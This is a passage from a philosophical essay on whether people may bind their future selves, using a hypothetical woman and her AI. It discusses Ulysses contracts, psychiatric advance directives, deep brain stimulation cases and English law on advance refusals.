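Strohmaier (2021), in a review also called *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Pettigrew's book as a general and ambitious recipe for people whose values change. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, admires the book but doubts that it gives much practical guidance, because almost everything depends on the weights, which Pettigrew thinks rationality hardly restricts.

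In Burri's example, Fernando can irrevocably promise a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but expects that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gives most weight to his present self, he should make the promise. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, although it seems at least as reasonable for her to favor the more generous values she will have later. Pettigrew's theory can allow this if she changes the weights, but then she is choosing them to fit a moral judgment she has already made. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

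Pettigrew later accepted that the weights remain open, writing in a short restatement of his view, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), that people's duties to their past and future selves leave "a lot of wiggle room". Ines could choose the weights herself, but she would be using her present values to decide how much her old ones matter. If her AI chose the weights, it could produce either answer while appearing only to do arithmetic.

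### Is the right to decide just a large weight?

A right to decide should not disappear because someone else, even an earlier self, feels strongly enough. Giving Ines's present self more weight therefore does not secure her authority at 60. If her present self gets 90% of the weight and her selves at 30 and 90 get 5% each, the enhancement scores +2.6 with the original numbers. But if Ines at 30 had been fanatical and valued it at −80, the score would be −1.0, and her 30-year-old self would have outvoted her present self with a weight of only 5%.

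Giving her present self all the weight would prevent this, but it would also imply that Ines has no reason to care what she will want at 90. It would then be prudent for her to spend her whole pension at 60 if she wanted to. A weight represents how much a self's values should influence the decision, so no weight can express both her right to decide alone and her reasons to consider the rest of her life.

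Pettigrew's own account keeps the two apart, since the present self makes the decision and the weights only tell her what to consider. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, also criticizes the view that a person should always follow the plan that once seemed best to her. A plan covering her whole life would prevent her from ever acting on new preferences, and he sees no clear reason to give "the dead hand of the past" such a tight grip. (Agreements that people make specifically to block a later change of mind raise further questions.)

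Even if Ines owes her earlier self something, it does not follow that others may force her to honor it. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand money for them. Pettigrew replies in part that a person can have an obligation that others have no right to enforce. Ines's AI could remind her what she gave up to stay unenhanced and ask whether that still matters to her. If she has considered this and still wants the enhancement, the AI may tell her it thinks she is being imprudent, but it should help her arrange the appointment.

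## When may people bind their own future choices?

At 30, Ines asked her AI to hold her to her refusal of enhancement, because she thought she might one day want something different. Her request does not bind her if it lapses as soon as she changes her mind, but if it always holds, she can control at 30 how she lives at 60, whatever she wants by then. The usual defense of such arrangements relies on cases in which someone foresees a short period of bad judgment, and it does not obviously extend to a refusal meant to last for life.

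The standard example is Ulysses, or Odysseus in Greek, tied to the mast. In Homer's poem, the goddess Circe suggests the plan and tells him to block his crew's ears with wax. *The intimate contest for self-command*, by the economist Schelling (1980), begins with this passage.

### The parts of a Ulysses contract

A Ulysses contract has five parts: a trigger, someone who judges whether the trigger has occurred, someone who enforces the contract, a duration, and possibly a way out. In Ulysses' case the trigger is a location, so nobody has to judge his state of mind. His crew cannot hear him pleading, so he cannot persuade them to release him early. They untie him a short while later, when the ship has passed the Sirens.

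Psychiatric versions need more elaborate arrangements. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has been admitted to hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. When he is well, he asks doctors to detain and treat him at the first signs of mania, such as fast speech and irritability, because in the past they have waited until he had done great damage.

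Gergel and Owen propose that P list these signs with a clinician while he is well. If the signs appear, his team offers treatment. If he refuses it, they immediately assess whether he has capacity, using his list as evidence. They may treat him against his will only if they find that he has lost capacity.

| Part | Ulysses | P's directive, as Gergel and Owen would design it | Ines's refusal at 30 |
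|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The ship nears the Sirens | Signs of mania that P has listed | Any request for enhancement |
| Judge | Nobody needed | Clinicians who assess his capacity | Nobody named |
| Enforcer | The crew | Clinicians, overseen by a tribunal or court | Her AI |
| Duration | Until the ship has passed | The episode, guided by P's own suggestions | Life |
| Way out | None until then | P can revoke it whenever he has capacity | None |

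Ines has left out most of what makes the other two arrangements acceptable. Her request triggers the refusal whether she makes it in a panic or after ten years' thought.

### Temptation and changes of mind

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) distinguishes self-command from ordinary planning. Someone who books a ski trip eight months ahead is planning: she tries to guess what she will want then and chooses accordingly. Someone exercising self-command tries to defeat his own later preference, as when he asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he would stay up watching a film.

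Most people find it easy to take sides in such cases. If a friend asks us to keep his car keys from him when he is drunk, we feel bound by what he said when he was sober. According to Schelling, the philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), noticed that usually only one side plans ahead, and he took this as a guide to which self is authentic. The sober man makes arrangements against the drunk one, who thinks only about the next drink. Elster's test supports upholding Ines's refusal at 45 if she can think only of getting the drug during her crisis. At 60 she has been planning for a year, so the test gives no reason to favor the choice she made at 30.

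Schelling doubts that even the familiar cases are as easy as they look. In a film of *Moby-Dick*, three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to seal the wound. Ahab begs them to stop, although he understands what an unsealed wound would do to him. Schelling first thought the sailors were obviously right, because in Ahab's place he would thank them afterwards. He then wondered what his thanks would prove, since by then he would no longer be facing the hot iron. Similarly, if Ines's AI blocked the enhancement at 60 and she was glad at 70, she might simply have got used to the life she had.

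In another of Schelling's examples, a man makes a friend promise to let him die in certain degrading circumstances, whatever he says at the time. When those circumstances arise, he pleads to live and says he could not have known earlier what he knows now. He may be pleading out of the terror he predicted, or because he has learned something, but his friend has promised to ignore the plea in either case.

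The case for overruling someone is strongest when she foresaw a temporary state that now stops her from weighing her reasons. It is much weaker when she has weighed them and reached a different conclusion. Schelling imagines a smoker who has agreed to pay a penalty if anyone catches him smoking. He might discover that he is dying anyway, or somebody might invent harmless tobacco. Holding him to the agreement would then no longer serve its purpose. The same is true of holding someone to a refusal based only on surgical risks that have since disappeared.

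A change in her values is harder to deal with, because it may be exactly what she wanted to prevent. Enforcing her refusal would then do what she intended, so anyone who objects must argue that she had no right to bind her future choices in this way.

### Who can release the AI from its promise?

Normally, whoever receives a promise can cancel it. If a friend promises to drive Ines to the airport, she can tell him not to. The AI made its promise to Ines, so it seems she can cancel that too.

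When Schelling was writing, American law limited how far people could bind their own future choices. A man at a weight-loss camp could agree to pay the managers nothing if they let him leave early, but he could not authorize them to keep him there once he asked to go. A vow never to smoke again has no legal force, because a person can release himself from a promise to himself whenever he likes.

*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) quotes and criticizes Parfit's story of a nobleman who tries to bind his future choices. The nobleman, a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia, will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he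 loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self and not as her husband. In middle age he does ask, and she refuses. Parfit approves of her refusal because he thinks the self to whom she made the promise no longer exists and so cannot release her.

Beck argues that Parfit's own assumptions undermine this conclusion. If the older man is a different self, the younger one had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. About twenty years will have changed the wife too, so she may no longer be the self who promised. If enough of her earlier self remains to keep her partly bound, then enough of her husband's earlier self presumably remains to give him some right to release her.

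The first of these objections defeats Ines's refusal at 60, just as it did at 230. If the later woman is a different person, she cannot release the AI, but Ines also had no right to decide for her.

The nobleman's story is also persuasive partly because most readers want the peasants to have the land. Suppose instead that a greedy young landowner had made his wife promise never to let him give anything away, and then became a socialist at 50. Few people would admire her for holding him to his youthful values.

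### Commitments that outlive their reasons

If the nobleman had promised the land to the peasants themselves, he could not have cancelled the promise by losing his ideals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has to make promises, but people must keep the ones they make, and they owe this to the people they promised. This obligation to others is the best argument that a commitment can outlast the values behind it. Other people make plans that depend on our promises, and they could rely on very little if every promise lapsed when the person who made it came to value something else. The legal scholar Charles Fried, quoted by Schelling, adds that people are freer if they can bind themselves, because others can then count on them in more ambitious projects.

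The legal scholar Aditi Bagchi thinks theories of this kind are too optimistic about how much long commitments benefit the people who make them. In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Bagchi argues that we continually revise our values, and that binding obligations favor our old values over our new ones. People may still have to keep their promises, but mainly because of what they owe to others.

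When Ines refused enhancement, she promised nothing to anyone else. If she had promised her husband that they would grow old together unenhanced, she would owe him an explanation at 60, and might decide to keep her word, but he still could not forbid the operation. Courts often award damages for a broken contract instead of forcing someone to perform it, and Schelling suggests that allowing only damages for self-binding contracts would make them less effective but also less threatening.

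Perhaps Ines should be able to give up her right to change her mind even if nobody else is relying on her. Schelling calls it a paradox that full freedom includes the freedom to reduce one's own choices. John Stuart Mill argued for a limit on this freedom in *On Liberty* (1859). He reasoned that we let people make their own decisions because we value their liberty. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of that liberty, so respect for liberty cannot be a reason to enforce the sale.

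Ines gives up far less than a slave does. She can still choose her work, her friends and where she lives, so Mill's argument does not rule out every contract like hers. But it counts against enforcing this one for life. We should respect her decision about her own mind at 30 because people should control such decisions, and an irrevocable refusal would take that control away from her. She could take a vow instead, as monks do. A monk may build his life around his vow, and his order can help him keep it, but he can leave.

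### What people with bipolar disorder want

Many people with bipolar disorder lose capacity during episodes and recover it afterwards, so they can judge from experience whether they want others to overrule them. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* reports the views of 565 people, recruited through a British charity, on whether others should follow their advance plan even if they disagreed with it during an episode. Of these, 82% thought this was a good idea, 7% were ambivalent and 12% rejected it. Among those in favor, 89% said illness distorted their thinking.

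About half of the 65 people who rejected the idea had practical objections, for example that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the plan. Forty percent said their thinking could be valid when they were ill, and 40% raised concerns such as a loss of respect or rights. One person enjoyed being manic, got a lot done while manic, and expected psychiatrists to press for treatment anyway. Most of these opponents had been seriously ill themselves, since 57% had been in hospital for their mental health, compared with 63% of the supporters.

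*Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the survey answers of all 932 respondents with bipolar disorder. Respondents were more likely to want a self-binding plan made with their doctor if they had experienced compulsory treatment or if they trusted mental health services. Only about 6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, so the respondents may not represent everyone with the disorder.

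These results do not support binding someone like Ines at 60. The question was about disagreement during illness, and most respondents seem to have assumed that doctors would overrule them only after they had lost capacity. The survey did not cover whether a plan should still bind them if they changed their minds while well, which those who worried about outdated plans clearly did not want.

### Objections to self-binding directives

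*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) records every argument mentioned in 50 academic articles. The most common argument for the directives was that they promote autonomy (38 articles), and the most common objection was that they diminish it (26 articles). Both can be true, because writers mean different things by autonomy. A patient detained under her own directive cannot do what she wants now, but her life may go more as she planned.

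According to Stephenson and colleagues, Mill's argument about slavery and the objection to putting past wishes first both seem to apply only to directives that may overrule a patient who still has capacity. They recommend trying out directives that take effect only when the patient has lost capacity.

The review describes several more practical objections, citing Rebecca Dresser's 1982 article on these contracts among others. Nobody can predict accurately how a crisis will develop, so doctors might detain people unnecessarily. Others might pressure patients into signing. The state would also have to use physical force to carry out the contract. Schelling admired Dresser's article and concluded from it that a contract could be good for the patient and still conflict with wider constitutional principles.

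P's long history partly answers the worry about prediction, since he and his doctors have seen many of his episodes begin. Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* (2023) recommends that patients draw up directives in the presence of a neutral party to prevent undue pressure. The objection to force is harder to answer, although P is likely to face compulsory treatment anyway, later and after doing more damage.

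The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. Under the earlier version, doctors could apparently enforce a directive without finding that the patient lacked capacity. Gergel and Owen describe a directive that authorized six weeks of detention and treatment if a woman showed at least two of eight signs. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, which many healthy people also do around the December holidays.

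Few Dutch patients have made a self-binding directive. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with seven patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. The interviewees generally thought the benefits outweighed the risks, though people who had chosen to use directives were likely to say so. Having a directive was enough to make some patients continue treatment voluntarily. But a crisis can develop within days, and one nurse practitioner described a court authorization that did not come within the required three days.

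*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) follows one English patient, given the pseudonym Jessica, before, during and after an episode. Her clinicians postponed work on her directive when they noticed she was depressed, and she completed it after recovering. When she later became manic, she rejected it, saying she had made it while depressed. That was partly true, but the document included a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity and her own note that her thinking had cleared. She was detained, and almost a year afterwards she still wanted professionals to follow the wishes she had expressed when well. Only two of the 13 or more professionals she dealt with in the crisis had used the document.

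Jessica wanted the same thing before and after her episode and the opposite during it. Her later agreement doesn't prove that the doctors were right, as Schelling's doubts about Ahab suggest, but it does show that she returned to a settled view. Ines at 60 is not in an episode, and we have no reason to expect her to return to what she thought at 30, so only her earlier self would favor binding her.

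### A contract never to be enhanced

The psychiatric cases support part of Ines's refusal. If she is frightened at 45 and will probably feel differently in two weeks, her AI has good reason not to order the drug right away. But she is less able than P to describe the danger in advance. At 30, she has never been through such a crisis and can only guess which states will make her judgment unreliable.

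Ines may also want protection from other people. Schelling points out that people can gain bargaining power by limiting their own choices. If Ines's employer knows that she cannot get a memory drug quickly, the employer has less reason to threaten to dismiss her this week unless she takes one.

The objection to letting people bind themselves that appeals most to Schelling is that they might be coerced into "voluntary" restrictions. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilization. If refusals of enhancement became irrevocable, a strict religious community could demand one from every member at 18. A woman who signed to avoid losing her family would still be bound at 40, long after leaving the community.

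An absolute bar would also require more than the cooperation of Ines's AI, since she could go to a clinic herself. Schelling imagines a law under which people could choose never to be served alcohol again. Anyone who served them would commit an offense, and they might have a forehead tattoo so bartenders could recognize them. The equivalent for Ines would be a register of people whom no clinic may enhance, and the state would have to punish any clinic that enhanced her at her own request, even if she was capable of making the decision.

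The contract is hardest to defend when someone changes her mind after decades of reflection. By 60, Ines has seen how enhanced people live and what she has missed by refusing. She can explain why she refused and why she now thinks she was wrong. If her AI treated even this as a lapse, she would have no way to show that she had really changed her mind.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

Ines might still worry about changing too gradually to notice. The writer Scott Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary offer to Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. But suppose someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He might accept, since he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone. When he gets the same offer again, he has slightly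 less reason to refuse it. If the offers continue, he could become a murderer even though he agreed to every step.

Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to choose a limit before he takes the first pill, such as 95% of his original reluctance, and to set a penalty for going below it. If he waits, a later Gandhi will choose a lower limit.

Something similar could happen to Ines. She might take a drug to stay alert on a night flight, then before important meetings, then every working day, until an implant seemed a small further step. If each step left her with 97% of her previous reluctance, 20 steps would leave her with about 54% (0.97^20). Her AI could compare each new request with both what she said at 30 and what she did last month, and show her how far she had moved.

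But we know that Gandhi has changed for the worse, because murder is wrong, and that pills rather than arguments changed him. Neither is clear in Ines's case. People also lose their prejudices by small steps. A man who grew up hating foreigners might befriend one neighbor, then another, and end up with opinions that would have disgusted him at 20. It would have been wrong to stop him when he had lost 5% of his hatred.

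The size of the total change is therefore a reason for Ines to think again, but it does not show that she should go back. She has more reason to be suspicious if the enhancements themselves are weakening her reluctance. In that case, a reversal clause might protect her better than a refusal.

### A delay instead of a bar

Schelling notes that the law's main defense against impetuous decisions is to make people wait. Legislatures read a bill more than once, for example, and officials issue marriage licenses only during the day. A delay protects people who get carried away long enough to sign a document but would calm down before the wait ends.

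Suppose Ines replaces her lifelong bar with a 90-day delay. When she asks for an enhancement, her AI waits 90 days, asks whether she still wants it, and arranges it if she does. At 45, her crisis will be over long before the AI can order the drug. At 60, she gets her enhancement three months late, or immediately if the AI counts the year she has already spent considering it. The lifelong bar would also protect her at 45, but it would deny her the enhancement at 60. With a delay, nobody has to decide which Ines is the authentic one, because the AI acts only on a wish that has lasted at least 90 days.

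The delay should be longer than the states she is worried about. Gergel and Owen report that people who lose capacity during mania often regain it in about a month, so a 90-day delay would outlast many such episodes, while a one-week delay would not.

Some dangers will outlast any reasonable delay. An employer can keep up the pressure for a year, and gradual drift can take decades. Waiting may also do harm, for instance if an enhancement works only when a person has it before a certain age. Schelling warns that people who bind themselves need a way out in emergencies, but one they cannot abuse to escape the original commitment. Ines could let the AI shorten the delay if an independent doctor confirms that waiting would close off the option.

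Even a delay restricts a capable adult if she insists on having the enhancement today. Schelling thinks that giving up freedom is least dangerous when the government does not enforce it, which favors an arrangement that limits only what Ines's AI does for her. The AI could withhold its help for 90 days and remind her why she asked it to, but it should not hide information from her or interfere if she goes to a clinic herself. She chose the delay, it burdens her little, and she still makes the decision at the end. The same argument could not justify a delay of ten years, which for someone aged 60 might be little different from a ban.

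## Who decides when a brain intervention changes the wish itself?

A 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease had to choose between being able to move and being able to think clearly. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes deep in his brain, and the electrical stimulation (called deep brain stimulation) controlled his symptoms. But *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) reports that it also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to decide about his treatment, and a mood stabilizer did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgment came back but he could not get out of bed, and no setting let him both move and think clearly.

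The patient could live in a nursing home with his brain stimulation off, bedridden but clear-minded, or on a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move about. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because only then did he have the capacity to decide. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed there.

The doctors let the man decide, while he had capacity, how he would be treated without it, even though he was choosing to give it up. His choice resembles a self-binding directive, except that the doctors could check it later. If he begged to leave the ward, they could turn off the stimulation to restore his capacity and ask him again, though he would be bedridden while he answered. They probably should ask him again from time to time, since he chose the ward before he had lived there. Margo's wishes can't be checked this way because nobody can restore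 her capacity.

Philosophers disagree about why his choice mattered. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) writes that Kraemer thinks it had less to do with autonomy than with authenticity, roughly the sense of being oneself, while Glannon discusses it in terms of autonomy. Richter finds such readings somewhat speculative and notes that Kraemer relies on one patient's testimony. The doctors did not need to settle this because he had capacity in only one of the two states. Their decision would have been harder if he had had capacity in both and wanted different things in each.

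### Asking with the device on and off

*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) distinguishes two ways stimulation can affect a decision. A threshold effect gives a patient capacity or takes it away, as happened to the man with Parkinson's disease. A supra-threshold effect changes what a patient chooses while she keeps her capacity.

In their invented example of the second, Ruth has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease that lowers her mood, and she develops bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, she is unwilling to face a difficult operation that might remove the cancer, and leans toward a simpler one that would only improve her quality of life. With it off, she feels able to cope with the difficult operation. She understands and weighs the information both times, so her surgeons cannot use a test of capacity to decide which answer to follow.

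Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors ask a patient with a brain stimulator for her decision both with the device on and with it off. If she lacks capacity, they should switch it on or off and assess her again, since English law already requires them to take all practicable steps to help her decide. If she has capacity, they should offer to switch it and then repeat the question. They may have to wait up to a few hours for the effects of the current to wear off. If she gives the same answer both times, they can follow it. Meier and D'Sa describe five strategies for cases where her answers differ.

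| Strategy | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer she gives in the device's usual state | It reflects what she wants most of the time, so she is likely to accept the result afterwards | Her usual state may change, for instance if she later needs stronger stimulation |
| Follow her latest answer | She has had the most time to think, and little time passes before the treatment | She may have spent very little time in the state in which she gave it |
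| Follow her earliest answer | She will often have given it in her usual state | She has had the least time to think, and the law would have to change to let it override a later capable decision |
| Record her reasons in one state and show them to her in the other | She gets the fullest understanding of both answers | It takes a lot of clinicians' time, and she has no neutral state from which to judge |
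| Change the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one in both states | Nobody has to choose between her answers | It is often impossible, and it may leave her with hardly any choice |

Meier and D'Sa do not recommend one strategy for every case, because that would require a theory of which preferences are authentic. They point out that after years of use a stimulator can become part of someone's identity, so Ruth's authentic answer may be the one she gives with the device on rather than off.

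Showing Ruth her recorded reasons seems the best strategy when there is time, because it is the only one in which she examines why she disagrees with herself. Its serious limit is that people often cannot tell which of their thoughts the current has influenced, because they fit everything into one coherent story. If Ruth reads her confident reasons while her mood is low, she might find them naive.

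Doctors may not make a capable patient switch her device. According to Meier and D'Sa, they can only inform her, discuss the switch with her and recommend it, and she keeps her right to decide about her treatment if she says no. Doctors should also warn her before implantation that the device might influence her later decisions.

### Rita Leggett's implant

An implant can also change what someone wants without acting on their mood. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, was 49 when she joined a trial of a device made by NeuroVista. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity but did not stimulate it. A unit she carried gave her about 15 minutes' warning before a seizure, so she had time to take medication.

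According to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* (2023), a woman who had been having about three seizures a month had none during a two-year trial of a computer implanted in her brain. She could drive, see people and trust her own decisions. She came to feel that she and the device were one. Then the company NeuroVista ran out of money, and surgeons removed the device.

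Accounts differ on whether Leggett agreed to have her brain implant removed. According to the Star-Telegram, which drew on a case report, she was forced to. She tried to buy the device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. According to the case report, the company dismissed her "objections and resistance". *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a New Yorker article, gives a milder account. Leggett told its writer she was grateful that everyone had been sympathetic and had let her keep the device as long as possible. In this account, removal was inevitable because nobody would be there to help if the battery ran out, a lead broke or the site became infected.

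The two accounts may be compatible. A patient can go to the hospital and submit to an operation she would have done almost anything to avoid, because the only alternative is a device that nobody will maintain. Calling that a free choice would be misleading, but it also differs from operating on someone who refuses throughout.

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023), the case report, found lasting harm to the patient after her device was removed and possible evidence that the removal infringed her rights. Ienca has compared removing such a device without consent to removing an organ, and would allow it only when medically necessary. Unlike an organ, though, the device depended on a company for spare parts, and its battery lasted only three years. The company's failure to provide for her after the trial may have wronged her more than the removal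 did.

Leggett wanted to keep the device while she had it, wanted it back after losing it, and still missed it six years later. Her wish therefore passes a version of the test that Meier and D'Sa propose. She would not have wanted the device so badly if she had never tried it, so in that sense it caused her wish, but only by showing her what life without seizures was like.

One patient in the trial, Hannah Galvin, hated her device, though others grew attached to theirs. It correctly warned her of as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day that she had not known about. She became depressed, and was enormously relieved when surgeons removed it. For *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the patients, four of whom felt more confident or more in control with the device. The sample is tiny, but it suggests people cannot easily foresee how an implant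 will affect them.

### What a reversal clause asks for

Suppose the enhancement that Ines tries for three months at 50 is an implant that sharpens her memory. In her reversal clause, she tells her AI to have it switched off and taken out at the end of the trial, even if she objects. On the last day she refuses to give it up. *Neuroethics beyond Normal* (2016) calls reversibility "the core problem, not the easy answer" because enhanced people may not cooperate with having their devices decommissioned.

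One reason to enforce the clause is that Ines foresaw her objection. She expected to like the implant and did not trust that liking. If she had instead been mistaken about whether she would like it, she could learn from the trial and change her plans. She may also have agreed to the trial only because she thought somebody would end it. If nobody enforces reversal clauses, cautious people have to choose between refusing an enhancement and risking that they will never want to go back.

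Her suspicion could also be justified. If a drug made people love the drug, everyone who took it would praise it, whether or not it had improved their lives. If the implant works on Ines in this way, her enthusiasm after three months is very weak evidence that it has improved hers.

The argument against enforcing Ines's reversal clause is that she has capacity, and somebody would have to operate on her while she refused. The clause faces the objection to using force, which her original refusal avoided. Clinicians who enforce a self-binding directive also use force, but in the most defensible versions they do so only after the patient has lost capacity. Under the ordinary legal rule, Ines may withdraw the instruction.

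The origin of Ines's new wish is not enough to discredit it, either. Leggett's wishes changed because her device worked. Ines may want to keep her implant because she can now remember every conversation with her late mother and finds this precious. If we discount every wish the trial produces, she cannot learn anything from it.

The objection to altering a capable person against her will seems decisive when the clause requires surgery. It has less force when the enhancement is a drug that Ines takes every day. Her AI could carry out the clause by not ordering more, and she could still go to a clinic herself. The argument for the 90-day delay also supports letting the AI withhold help in this way, with a similar limit on how long.

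### When the later self is more capable

The arguments about dementia mostly favor the earlier self because the later one has lost some ability. Dworkin upheld Margo's directive because she had lost the ability to overturn it. Once enhanced, Ines can understand the clause, remember why she wrote it and consider how it fits into her life, perhaps better than she could when she wrote it. Dworkin's argument from autonomy therefore supports her right to cancel the clause. Dresser's doubts about directives written in ignorance also favor her, because before the trial she did not know what being enhanced would be like.

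McMahan favors the earlier Margo because she was more rational and represented the longer part of her life. In Ines's case, these two reasons support different selves, so his view gives no clear answer. The enhanced Ines may be more rational, but she has existed for three months, after fifty years without the implant.

Enhanced Ines has the right to decide because she has capacity now, and she would have that right even if the implant had not made her any cleverer. Capacity is a threshold, and ability above it adds no authority. A professor has no more right than a bus driver to make decisions about her own body. If greater ability did give greater authority, doctors could override Ines's refusal before she had ever been enhanced, on the grounds that a more intelligent Ines would approve.

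A better memory also doesn't make Ines a better judge of whether enhancement is good for her. It gives her more facts, but it may also help her invent reasons for keeping an enhancement she would have kept anyway. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, argue that a change in a patient's values or self-image after brain stimulation is not wrong in itself, and that we should ask whether the patient finds it disruptive or liberating. That is sensible for most patients. Ines would probably say she found it liberating, but she predicted this answer and asked others not to rely on it.

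An implant could also improve one ability and damage another. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, after receiving deep brain stimulation, attacked hospital staff and his family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that his aggression varied with the strength of the current. Mania is among the most common psychiatric disorders reported after stimulation of the area usually targeted in Parkinson's disease, according to *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*.

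If Ines could recite whole books but had become too reckless to weigh the risks of keeping the implant, she would lack capacity for that decision. The clause would then work like an ordinary advance directive, and doctors would have good reason to switch the implant off. If her behavior changes during the trial, somebody should assess her capacity, but they shouldn't presume she has lost it just because she has the implant.

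### A pause before the final decision

Ines could ask for a temporary pause instead of permanent reversal. Before the operation, she could agree that the implant will switch itself off after three months and stay off for one month. Just before the pause, her AI would record her reasons for wanting to keep the implant, so that she could read them in her own words while it was off. The AI would then ask whether she wanted the implant back and, if she did, help her arrange it. An AI that already talks with her most days can easily keep such a record, which partly answers the complaint that this strategy takes too much of clinicians' time.

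The pause needs to be much longer than the few hours the current takes to wear off. Leggett told researchers that living without her device was very hard at first. Gilbert quotes another user, who compared losing a device to the trauma after a spinal cord injury. If the AI asked Ines on the first day, it might learn only that she was in shock. After a month she would have some idea of what returning to her old life was like, although for some people even a month without the device could be a serious harm.

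Pausing the implant would give Ines nearly everything that forced removal could legitimately give her. After removal she would still have capacity and could ask for the implant again the next day. Her AI would have no better reason to refuse her then than it has when she is 60. So even a fully enforced clause could only make her consider once, without the implant's influence, whether she wants it, and a pause does that without an operation.

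The pause would not make Ines exactly who she was when she wrote the clause. Meier and D'Sa point out that implanted electrodes leave permanent scars, that long stimulation may cause other lasting changes, and that people remember what they experienced in the other state. Ines will know what she is missing, which is a reason to listen to her, but any permanent effect on her preferences would make her answer a less reliable check on the implant. A short trial is therefore safer than a long one. A reversal clause would be useless for an enhancement that nobody can reverse, such as some genetic changes, so she would have to decide beforehand.

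If Ines wants the implant both when it is on and when it is off, her AI should help her keep it. Her wish might still be unwise, but it could no longer plausibly exist only because the implant is running. If she wants it only while it is on, the five strategies conflict. Her latest answer, given during the pause, is to leave it off. Her answer in her usual state is the same, if "usual" means the state she has been in for most of her life. But Meier and D'Sa were discussing decisions about other treatments, such as Ruth's cancer surgery. Ines is deciding about the device itself, so she is also choosing which state will be usual from now on.

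In that situation the result may depend on when she is asked. She would keep the implant if she made the final decision before the pause, and give it up if she decided during the pause. She should therefore settle before the trial when she will make the final decision, so that neither her AI nor the clinic can get the answer it prefers by choosing the moment. Since she was worried that the implant would win her over, it makes sense for her to decide while it is off. She might also find an arrangement she accepts whether the implant is on or off, such as using it only at work.

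Once enhanced, Ines may still refuse the pause and go to a clinic to have the timer cancelled. Her AI can show her what she wrote at 50 and urge her to go through with the month, but nobody may switch off her implant by force while she has capacity. Her AI should explain this to her before the trial begins. If she cannot bear the possibility of becoming someone who refuses to go back, she should not get the implant.

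## What counts as withdrawing a refusal?

While Ines has capacity, she can withdraw her refusal of enhancement just by saying so. After she loses capacity, someone may have to work out whether she had already withdrawn it. By 85 she might have spent ten years reading about implants, or married a man who has one, without ever mentioning what she decided at 30. English judges have considered whether conduct like this ends a refusal, mostly in cases about Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids blood transfusions.

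### How a refusal ends in English law

Sections 24 to 26 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* govern advance refusals of treatment. Section 24 lets adults make such a refusal and later withdraw all or part of it.

Under section 25, a refusal can become invalid in three ways. The person may have withdrawn it while she had capacity, later signed a lasting power of attorney that gives someone else authority over the same treatment, or "done anything else clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision". A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, with a witnessed signature and a statement that it applies even if life is at risk. Ines could refuse enhancement aloud, though she might find that refusal harder to prove later.

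Section 26, which gives refusals their legal force, also protects doctors who make mistakes about them. It protects a doctor who withholds treatment if she reasonably believes that a valid refusal applies, and a doctor who gives treatment unless she is satisfied that one applies. Halliday (2011), in *Legislating to give effect to precedent autonomy*, argues that this leaves doctors a lot of discretion, because they may treat if they have any remaining doubt. Even so, one hospital trust paid £45,000 to the family of Brenda Grant after feeding her artificially for 22 months against her written instructions (Ruck Keene 2026, *Advance Decisions*).

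### The Jehovah's Witness who became engaged to a Muslim

The phrase about inconsistent conduct reflects an earlier case, *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003). A young woman known as AE had signed a detailed, witnessed refusal of blood while she was a Jehovah's Witness. Two years later she needed a transfusion to save her life and could not decide for herself. She had never withdrawn the refusal, but she had become engaged to a Muslim and planned to return to Islam. Her father asked the court to let doctors give her blood, and the judge, Munby, agreed.

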